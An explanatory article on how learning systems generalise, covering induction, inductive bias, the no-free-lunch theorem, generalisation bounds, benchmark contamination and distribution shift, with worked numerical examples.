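# Generalisation in learning systems, and how people and machines are compared

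## What a learning system is, and why examples alone do not fix the rule

Generalisation is applying what was learned from past examples to new cases. A child who has seen a few dogs and correctly names a new one has generalised, and so has an email filter that stops a spam message unlike any in its records. Psychologists study this ability in people and animals. It is also the goal of machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules, because a program that could only repeat its examples would be a lookup table.

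Generalisation can mean handling new cases of a familiar kind, coping when conditions change, combining familiar parts in new ways, or learning a whole new task. These abilities differ considerably in difficulty. People often claim that machines generalise worse than humans, but the claim is hard to assess without knowing which ability the speaker means.

A learning system is any person or program whose behaviour on new cases depends on past examples or experience. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that "generalisation" can mean the process of forming a rule, the resulting rule, or the application of that rule to new data. Tests nearly always measure the application, so researchers have to infer the process.

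### A learner and its parts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty before anyone eats it. The input is three features of the bowl: whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. The label is either tasty or not tasty. Three two-way features make 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A rule assigns a label to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner is a procedure that takes some labelled bowls and returns one of these rules.

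The training set is the labelled bowls that the learner receives. The test set is the bowls that the experimenter keeps back to check the rule afterwards. The experimenter keeps them separate because a learner that had only memorised its training bowls would label all of those correctly. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over the test set is the error rate.

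Most learning programs use a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than choosing from a written list of rules. For the oatmeal, the formula might give a weight to each of "hot", "bright" and "reeking", add up the weights of the features present, and label the bowl tasty if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the three weights and the threshold until the loss on the training set is low. A large language model has billions of parameters, but training it also means adjusting them to lower the loss.

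### Many rules fit the same examples

Take the numbers 2, 4, 8. Most people continue with 16, because each number doubles the last. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. Adding 2 and 4 by turns gives 10. In fact any continuation at all has a rule behind it. The expression

2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

equals 2, 4 and 8 at the first three places whatever c is, since the added term is zero there, and at the fourth place it equals 16 + 6c. Someone who wants the next number to be 100 sets c to 14. A fourth example would eliminate most of these rivals, and one more factor in the product would make a fresh supply.

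Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the same point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, using a finite setting where the competing functions can be counted. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Exactly 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit those three examples. For the input 0, each of the 19 possible outputs is given by 19¹⁵ of these functions. The rule "the output equals the input" gives 0, while a cubic formula that fits the examples just as well (in arithmetic that wraps round at 19) gives 9.

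Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning procedures, shows that a rule from a small family of formulas will probably do about as well on new cases as it did in training. This gives some reason to distrust the cubic if it comes from a bigger family, since big families can fit anything. But Ebtekar and colleagues put their cubic into a family of 361 formulas, exactly as many as there are straight lines in the same setting. Choosing a small family therefore doesn't tell us which one contains the true rule. Preferring low powers of x isn't safe either, since it does very badly on a rule as simple as rounding down to the nearest ten.

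David Hume raised this problem in 1739, when he asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. According to Henderson's reconstruction in *The Problem of Induction*, the inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and an argument from experience would already rely on it.

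Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, showed that assuming a pattern will continue doesn't help us predict anything until we specify the pattern. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the first emerald examined after the date, green in one case and blue in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a language that started from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green", so the mention of a date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out.

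### Inductive bias

Suppose the oatmeal learner has seen six of the eight bowls and none was tasty. Four of the 256 rules still fit, because each of the two remaining bowls could be tasty or not. For each of those bowls, two of the four rules give "tasty" and two give "not tasty". A learner that does not prefer any fitting rule to another therefore has no basis for predicting either bowl, and the same would be true after any six bowls. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that an unbiased learner can only reproduce its examples. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This is now usually called inductive bias, and the term does not imply prejudice or error.

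A bias can exclude rules. The weights-and-threshold formula can express only 104 of the 256 oatmeal rules; it cannot express, for example, "tasty if hot or bright but not both". A bias can also rank the rules that remain. The formula can express all four rules that fit the six bowls, so a learner that uses it needs a further preference to choose one. A preference for small weights would lead it to conclude that oatmeal is never tasty.

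A prior is a preference expressed as a probability for each rule before any examples arrive. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if the prior gives every rule the same probability, no amount of data changes the prediction for any new case. The examples eliminate the rules that contradict them, but the remaining rules stay equally probable.

A learner can get much of its bias from experience, by noticing which preferences worked on earlier problems, but it has to start with some preference. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when each past problem is treated as an example and the next problem as the new case, so past problems alone do not determine which preference will work next. The initial preference comes from a designer or, for people, partly from evolution.

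### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the point into a theorem. Its simplest version concerns a finite set X of possible inputs with two possible labels. Call the true labelling the target, f. Choose any learner A and any set S of training inputs that leaves out at least one member of X. Then

(1 / 2^|X|) · Σ_f error(A, f, outside S) = 1/2,

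where the sum runs over all 2^|X| possible targets and the error is the share of inputs outside S that the learner gets wrong. Averaged over every possible target with equal weight, every learner does exactly as well as guessing.

To prove this, we take an input x that the learner has not seen and pair each target with the one that differs from it only at x. Both targets produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer at x for both, and that answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

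The result has the odd consequence that, over all targets, a standard way of choosing between learners does only as well as its opposite. The standard way, cross-validation, holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the part held back. Wolpert also considered anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

The result depends on counting all targets equally, so it does not show that learning is hopeless or that all methods are equally good in practice. Counting them equally treats the label of each unseen case as a fair coin toss, unconnected to anything already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that early critics replied that this simply defines a universe in which nobody can learn.

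Almost nothing in such a universe has a pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of data. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 2^(k−1) can be printed by a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For a saving of 20 bits, that is at most one string in 524,288. Real data sets can be compressed by far more than 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. They could still prove that the networks would generalise. They also found that language models with random, untrained parameters already tended to generate simple number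 sequences. Researchers do not choose data sets at random, so this is evidence about the problems people care about, which are the ones at issue here.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert calls the equal weights a tool, and he never offered them as a description of the world. He concludes that a learner succeeds to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it actually faces. Knowing that the world has structure is not enough to determine which learner suits it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter showed that a prior in favour of simple rules makes some learners better than others. Wolpert replies that they assumed a prior and then found that it favoured certain learners, which the theorem allows.

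He seems right about that, but simplicity is itself hard to define. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the length of a description depends on the language, so a suitable code can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity, which is the same problem that grue raises. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which makes the starting point part of the definition.

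Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights and has not done so. They accept a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average, which is that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. They add that many standard methods also use a set of candidate rules supplied by the user, and that we can fairly expect such a method to do as well as possible given that set. By that standard, cross-validation does beat its opposite.

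The theorem does not favour either people or machines, because it assumes a learner with no useful prior knowledge. Ilievski and colleagues mention it when contrasting statistical systems with people, who have strong priors about the physical and social world, but a trained machine has useful prior knowledge too.

### How a language model gets its starting point

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions well. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The system makes attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some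 of them, and training makes attempts like those more likely.

In-context learning changes none of a model's parameters. For example, a user puts three English words and their Welsh equivalents in the prompt, adds a fourth English word, and the model supplies the Welsh. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work that likens in-context learning to updating a prior on evidence.

Pretraining and the finished model are two different learners. Pretraining takes in a library of text and returns a set of parameters. The finished model takes in three word pairs and returns a translation, with a bias that comes from the library. Whether the system learned Welsh vocabulary from three examples or from millions depends on which learner we mean.

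### What "does it generalise?" leaves out

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 complains that people who discuss language models mean something different by "generalization" each time. shash42 proposes a continuous scale of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. This is an improvement, but a speaker can leave other things unstated besides distance.

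A claim that a learner generalises should specify the cases it covers, the amount of data used, the learner's starting point and the standard of comparison. The two untasted bowls come from the same kitchen as the other six, and a rule that holds for them may fail in a kitchen that uses different oats. One learner may need six bowls and another six million to arrive at the same rule, and the test score will not show the difference. The starting point includes a program's formula and any pretraining, or a person's years of eating breakfast. A score of 80 per cent is poor compared with a panel of cooks who manage 95, but rather good compared with hotel guests who manage 60.

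## New cases from the same source as the training data

The easiest new cases to analyse are those from the same source as the training examples, such as the next bowl from the same kitchen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning relies on "one simple trick", splitting the data into a training set and a test set. This trick has a mathematical guarantee, but only under conditions that training on data from the web can easily break.

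### Risk and the generalisation gap

Learning theory describes the source as a probability distribution D over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. For the kitchen, D gives the frequency of each kind of bowl and the chance that such a bowl is tasty. The true risk of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

L(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this without knowing D. A learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of its n examples that the rule gets wrong:

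L̂(h) = (number of examples with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n.

The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error, L(h) − L̂(h). A rule with a training error of 2 per cent and a true risk of 10 per cent has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap does not make a rule good, since a rule that is wrong half the time both in training and on new cases has no gap.

The theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from the same D. If fifty of the bowls came out of one pot, they are not independent, and they are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. If the kitchen changes its oats, the new bowls come from a different D. True risk also includes errors on familiar inputs that turn up again, whereas Wolpert's theorem covers only unseen ones. A lookup table can therefore have a low true risk when the same few cases keep recurring.

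### What a test score guarantees

Suppose someone fixes a rule and then draws n test items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true risk:

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 items, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points either way. A measured error of 12 per cent then means a true risk between about 10.6 and 13.4 per cent. With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points. The result holds for any D and any rule, however complicated.

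A rule's error on a sample is a reliable estimate of its error on new cases only if the rule was fixed before the sample was seen. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten heads in ten tosses. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and we learn nothing about the coin from that person's record. Similarly, when a learner searches through many rules and keeps the one with the best training score, its training error tends to underestimate its error on new cases.

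### Choosing among many rules

To allow for the search, we can demand that the estimate be close for every rule at once. If the learner chooses from a finite set H and we allow each rule a failure probability of δ/|H|, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

For the 256 oatmeal rules, with 1,000 tasted bowls and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single fixed rule. The margin depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, so a million rules would give a margin of 9.4 points.

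Neural networks are far outside this range. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is √(22.2 million / 100,000), or nearly 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take more than four billion examples.

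Counting settings is crude, because many settings produce almost the same rule, and it cannot handle infinite families. Learning theorists therefore use capacity, a measure of how flexibly a family of rules can fit data. The best-known version is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows that rules that label points "yes" inside one interval on a line have dimension 2, since they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points yes, no, yes. Upright rectangles in the plane have dimension 4. If a family can fit any labels on a set of points, fitting the actual labels is no evidence for the chosen rule.

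For problems with two labels, given enough examples and whatever the distribution, a family's training errors reliably track its true risks exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the VC dimension. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a family built from sine waves that has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. A small family, however, may contain no good rule. A learner with too small a family underfits, meaning that it misses real patterns, and one with too large a family may overfit, meaning that it treats accidents of the training set as patterns.

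### Networks that fit random labels

By this reasoning, large networks should overfit badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much such networks could memorise. Their data was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They trained several kinds of network on the true labels, then the same kinds on labels picked at random. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, which means techniques that discourage complicated fits.

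| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

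Chance accuracy is 10 per cent. Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, size and training procedure were the same. Capacity is a property of the family of rules, so it was also the same in both runs and cannot explain the difference.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why generalisation cannot be put down to training reaching only a small, simple part of what a network can express. If the reachable part were simple, the network could not have fitted the random labels. Regularisation does not explain generalisation either, since switching on both of the techniques in the CIFAR-10 comparison raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

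Noisy labels cause a further problem for the classical approach. If a share q of the labels is unpredictable, no rule can have a true risk below q. A network that fits its training set perfectly then has a gap of at least q between its training error and its true risk, however large the training set is, so no theorem that proves the gap shrinks towards zero can apply to it.

### Double descent

Statistics textbooks traditionally drew test error as a U-shaped curve. As the family of rules grows, error on new cases first falls, because the family contains better rules, and then rises, because the learner starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues followed the curve past the point where the family is just large enough to fit every training example. Error fell again, and could drop below the lowest point of the U. This pattern, called double descent, attracted a lot of attention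 as a puzzle about deep learning, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work from 1989 and reproduces it with a simple linear model.

The linear case, where a formula with d adjustable weights is fitted to n data points, also shows how this can happen. When d equals n, normally exactly one setting of the weights fits every point, noise included, and those weights may be enormous. When d is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest weights. Extra weights give the method more settings to choose from, so the chosen fit can become smoother. Sterkenburg and colleagues note a later criticism that, for several methods other than deep networks, the ordinary U-shaped curve returns if capacity is measured by the effective number of parameters.

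### Why large networks generalise anyway

Wilson's explanation is based on what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simpler rules that does not exclude complicated ones. His example is a high-degree polynomial trained with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the weight on the j-th power of x and γ is greater than 1. The penalty is larger for higher powers, so the trained polynomial relies on them only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, on three problems and at every training set size.

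A bound for this situation replaces the count of rules with a prior P, which has to be chosen before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If every rule in a finite set has the same prior probability, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound is the same as before. But with 50,000 examples, a rule with prior probability 2^−1000 has a margin of only about 8 points, even if the family is infinite. A prior can favour rules with short descriptions, so a trained network that compresses into a small file gets a useful guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single rule to a spread of good parameter settings.

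These bounds can be surprisingly tight. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95 per cent probability, caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 per cent. The bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones, which was not possible using capacity. Earlier work that Wilson describes found informative bounds for networks trained on real handwritten digits and uninformative bounds for networks trained on noisy versions.

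It is less clear why training finds compressible networks. Wilson thinks that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples, is commonly given too much credit. In one experiment he cites, networks found by drawing parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones. On this view, settings that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that do not. Wilson regards it as an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

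In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2021) study generalisation without using the training error. They compared the test errors of two identical networks, one trained on 50,000 images 100 times each and the other on 5 million different images once each. To get enough images, they used a generative model to make synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10. The two networks had very similar test errors, and across 500 randomly chosen architectures the difference was often within 3 percentage points. If this holds generally, a network that generalises well from limited data is one that learns quickly when data are unlimited, and explaining generalisation becomes a matter of explaining speed of learning. But the finding is experimental, covers image classification, and applies only until the network with limited data has nearly fitted its training set.

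Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the appeal to simplicity still leaves a gap. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole family of rules, while the newer accounts concern the simplicity of individual rules, which depends on the language used to describe them. They accept that PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative, but say that the bounds are tight only when the data happen to suit the prior. This seems a fair objection to using the bounds as an explanation of generalisation, but not to using them as a guarantee. A bound is valid whatever the data are like, and a small value guarantees that a particular network will do well on new draws. But it does not explain why photographs of cats and trucks have regularities that a compressible network can capture.

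### Memorisation

A learner has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because the example, or a copy of it, was in its training data. Memorisation and generalisation can occur in the same network. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the training labels, the networks fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily as more labels were randomised instead of jumping to chance level. The networks had learned the pattern in the remaining labels and memorised the randomised ones. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that a learner has only memorised.

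### Using one test set again and again

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule chosen without looking at the test items. Researchers usually test one version of a model, change it in response to the score, and test again. This breaks the condition because earlier scores influence later choices. If researchers had instead fixed 1,000 rules in advance, the finite-set bound would give a margin of only 2.3 points for 10,000 items.

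In a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no items that reveals the score of every entry, a contestant could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses, reverse each set that scored below half, and then take a majority vote on every item. The combined entry would score about 60 per cent on this test but 50 per cent on new items, because the contestant would have learned about this test's answers and nothing about the subject. Ordinary research extracts the answers much less efficiently, but Google has described the same pattern in machine-learning competitions, where scores on a public leaderboard keep improving while true performance does not.

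In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) compares checking many choices against one test set to testing so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one passes a significance test by luck. The reusable holdout is a procedure for making a long series of these checks without losing the test set's guarantee. A simpler check is to collect new items, as researchers did for ImageNetV2, a second test set for a widely used collection of photographs.

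### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training data. If a model would get 60 per cent of new questions right but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent. A longer test with the same share of leaked items would reduce the random error in the score, but the score would still be about eight points too high.

Models trained on the web are especially likely to have seen test material during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including through test files copied from public repositories, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and fine-tuning data modelled on the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy items are more likely to leak than hard ones written by specialists, so the hard items give a better indication of what a model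 can do.

Exact copies appear to be rare where developers look for them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open-source language models, reports a scan of all the training data for short runs of text shared with test items. In the worst-affected part, 0.026 per cent of documents matched. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

But a scan for matching text misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, using a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training. They found duplicates for 76 per cent of the test problems in CodeForces,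 a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. These figures are compatible with the low rate in *K2-Horizon*, because a small share of a huge collection can still include something close to every test item.

Earlier exposure to test problems is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary education. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a task many human programmers will also have practised. Whether prior practice spoils the test depends on whether the test is meant to measure skill at familiar exercises or the ability to work out something new.

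Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, while accuracy on a related detective test barely changed. They call this shallow generalisation. The higher MuSR score reflected a real improvement on new puzzles of the same kind, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of general reasoning.

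The evidence for shallowness is weaker than that comparison suggests, because Olmo 3 started out scoring close to chance on the detective test. The gains on MBPP did carry over to a second programming test, where accuracy rose from 55 to 67 per cent. On a set of logic puzzles, the reworked items hardly helped. In a more realistic experiment, with four duplicates of each affected item per 10,000 training examples, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR puzzles than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference came from the model without duplicates getting worse during training.

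Larger commercial models have memorised test material too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a popular test made of 500 real software problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because memorisation can inflate them and partly because many of the hardest tasks rejected correct solutions. It recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but a later audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the replacement's tasks were broken.

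When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable. According to the paper, this does not make every high score suspect, but testers can rarely rule contamination out.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that keep adding new items, each paired with a related test to show whether gains carry over. Items written after a model's training data ends cannot appear in that data word for word. But they may concern newer software or later events, in which case they no longer come from the same distribution as the training data. A score on such items still estimates the model's risk on newer material, but the bounds that connect training error to true risk no longer apply.

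## Test conditions that differ from training

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. For example, a shift occurs when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, a kitchen changes its oats, or a company sells software in a country where its developers collected no data. Guarantees that assume all examples come from a single source then do not apply. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance despite a shift, while in-distribution performance is performance on new cases from the training distribution.

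### Which part of the distribution changes

Probability theory allows us to split the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x) = p(y) · p(x given y).

In the first version, p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y given x) is the chance of each label for that input. In the second, p(y) is how common each label is and p(x given y) is how often each input occurs among examples with that label.

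Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y given x) does not. For example, a kitchen may serve more cold oatmeal in summer, although a cold bowl is as likely to be tasty as before. Under concept shift, p(y given x) changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

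Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x given y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program trained to predict pneumonia when 0.1 per cent of patients have it, and still used during a winter outbreak. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10 per cent of other patients. When 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 0.9 per cent chance of having it. When 5 per cent have it, the chance is 32 per cent. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a cough is now much stronger evidence of pneumonia, so a program that learned the old odds will miss cases.

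The names for these shifts are not standard. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what is called concept shift here, and "full shift" for a change in both p(x) and p(y given x).

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

Lipton and colleagues show how useful an assumption can be. Suppose the program flags 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 2 per cent of the others, and in January it flags 5.9 per cent of all patients. If only the share q of patients with pneumonia has changed, then

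0.8q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.059,

which gives q = 5 per cent. The hospital has estimated the size of the outbreak without a single new diagnosis. But a new X-ray machine that raised the false alarm rate from 2 to 5.8 per cent would also produce a flag rate of 5.9 per cent, with no outbreak at all. The flag rate can't tell the hospital which of these has happened. Lipton and colleagues say that detecting and correcting a shift from unlabelled test data is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes.

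If nothing has to stay fixed between training and test, a learner can get almost every answer wrong. With two possible labels, reversing every label at test time reduces an accuracy of 95 per cent to 5 per cent, whatever the learner did in training.

One classical approach assumes that the two distributions are close. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the result,

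|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. If the distance is 0.1, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on D has at least 80 per cent on D′. But if it is always possible to tell which of two cameras took a picture, the distance between their pictures is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy at all. Ilievski and colleagues confirm that no guarantee is available for the general case.

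### Cows, camels and shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the common example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of each. A rule that uses only the background ("grass means cow") scores 95 per cent on the training distribution and about 95 per cent on a held-out test set drawn from it, so the usual check does not reveal the shortcut. If the association is reversed in the test, so that only 5 per cent of backgrounds match, the rule scores 5 per cent.

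This is a covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, since a cow on sand is still labelled "cow". But it amounts to a concept shift for a learner that uses only the background, because the chance that a picture with grass shows a cow has fallen from 95 to 5 per cent.

A learner can come to rely on the background by doing exactly what its designers asked. Suppose a second rule uses the animal's shape and is right only 90 per cent of the time, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14 per cent of the training pictures, and the background rule is right in about two-thirds of those. To minimise errors on the training distribution, a learner that has only the two rules' outputs should therefore always follow the background rule.

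Shortcuts also cause trouble when the animal's shape alone would be enough for a perfect score. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple classifiers on such tasks and found two reasons. Roughly, the geometric reason is that a classifier that starts by using the background needs only a small correction to fit the few pictures where the background doesn't match the animal, and the statistical reason is that gradient descent can take a very long time to remove the weight it gave to the background early on.

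Language models use shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues describe studies in which models often got the answer right from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the examples tended to use negative words when writing contradictions, so a model could predict a contradiction from a word like "not".

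### What invariance and causal methods assume

If training data come from several domains, such as different countries or hospitals, a learner can look for cues that work equally well in all of them. Suppose the background matches the animal in 98 per cent of pictures from one country and 90 per cent from another, while shape is right 90 per cent of the time in both. The background is more accurate on the pooled pictures, at 94 per cent, but an invariance method would choose shape because its accuracy is the same in both countries. If the background matched in 94 per cent of pictures from each country, the method would not rule it out. Invariance methods assume that cues that were stable across the training domains will stay stable in the next one, and that the training domains differ enough to show which cues are shortcuts.

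Causal methods appeal to how the data arise. A cow's shape depends on its being a cow, while the grass around it depends on where it was photographed. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), Arjovsky and colleagues suggested in 2019 that out-of-distribution failures happen when a learner misses the causal factors and relies on correlations that are easier to fit. The direction of cause also helps to decide which shift to expect. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label.

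These are reasonable assumptions, but the training data cannot confirm them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about the single-distribution assumption behind ordinary training.

### How far accuracy falls

Even a very small shift in test conditions can lower accuracy considerably. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used as their main test for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

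Chance could explain only about one point of this. Another suspect was the repeated use of the old test set, since researchers had been adjusting their models to it for years. In that case recent models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than old ones. Across the models, the results followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly what they had scored on the original test. So a difference that careful researchers had tried to avoid, and did not notice while collecting the images, cost the best model 11 points.

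*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with larger shifts that happen in practice. Some test a model on domains that were absent from training. One of these has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the test uses cameras that supplied no training pictures. Others keep the same domains but judge the model on the group where it does worst. In one example, a model identified land use correctly in 55.3 per cent of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent of those from Africa.

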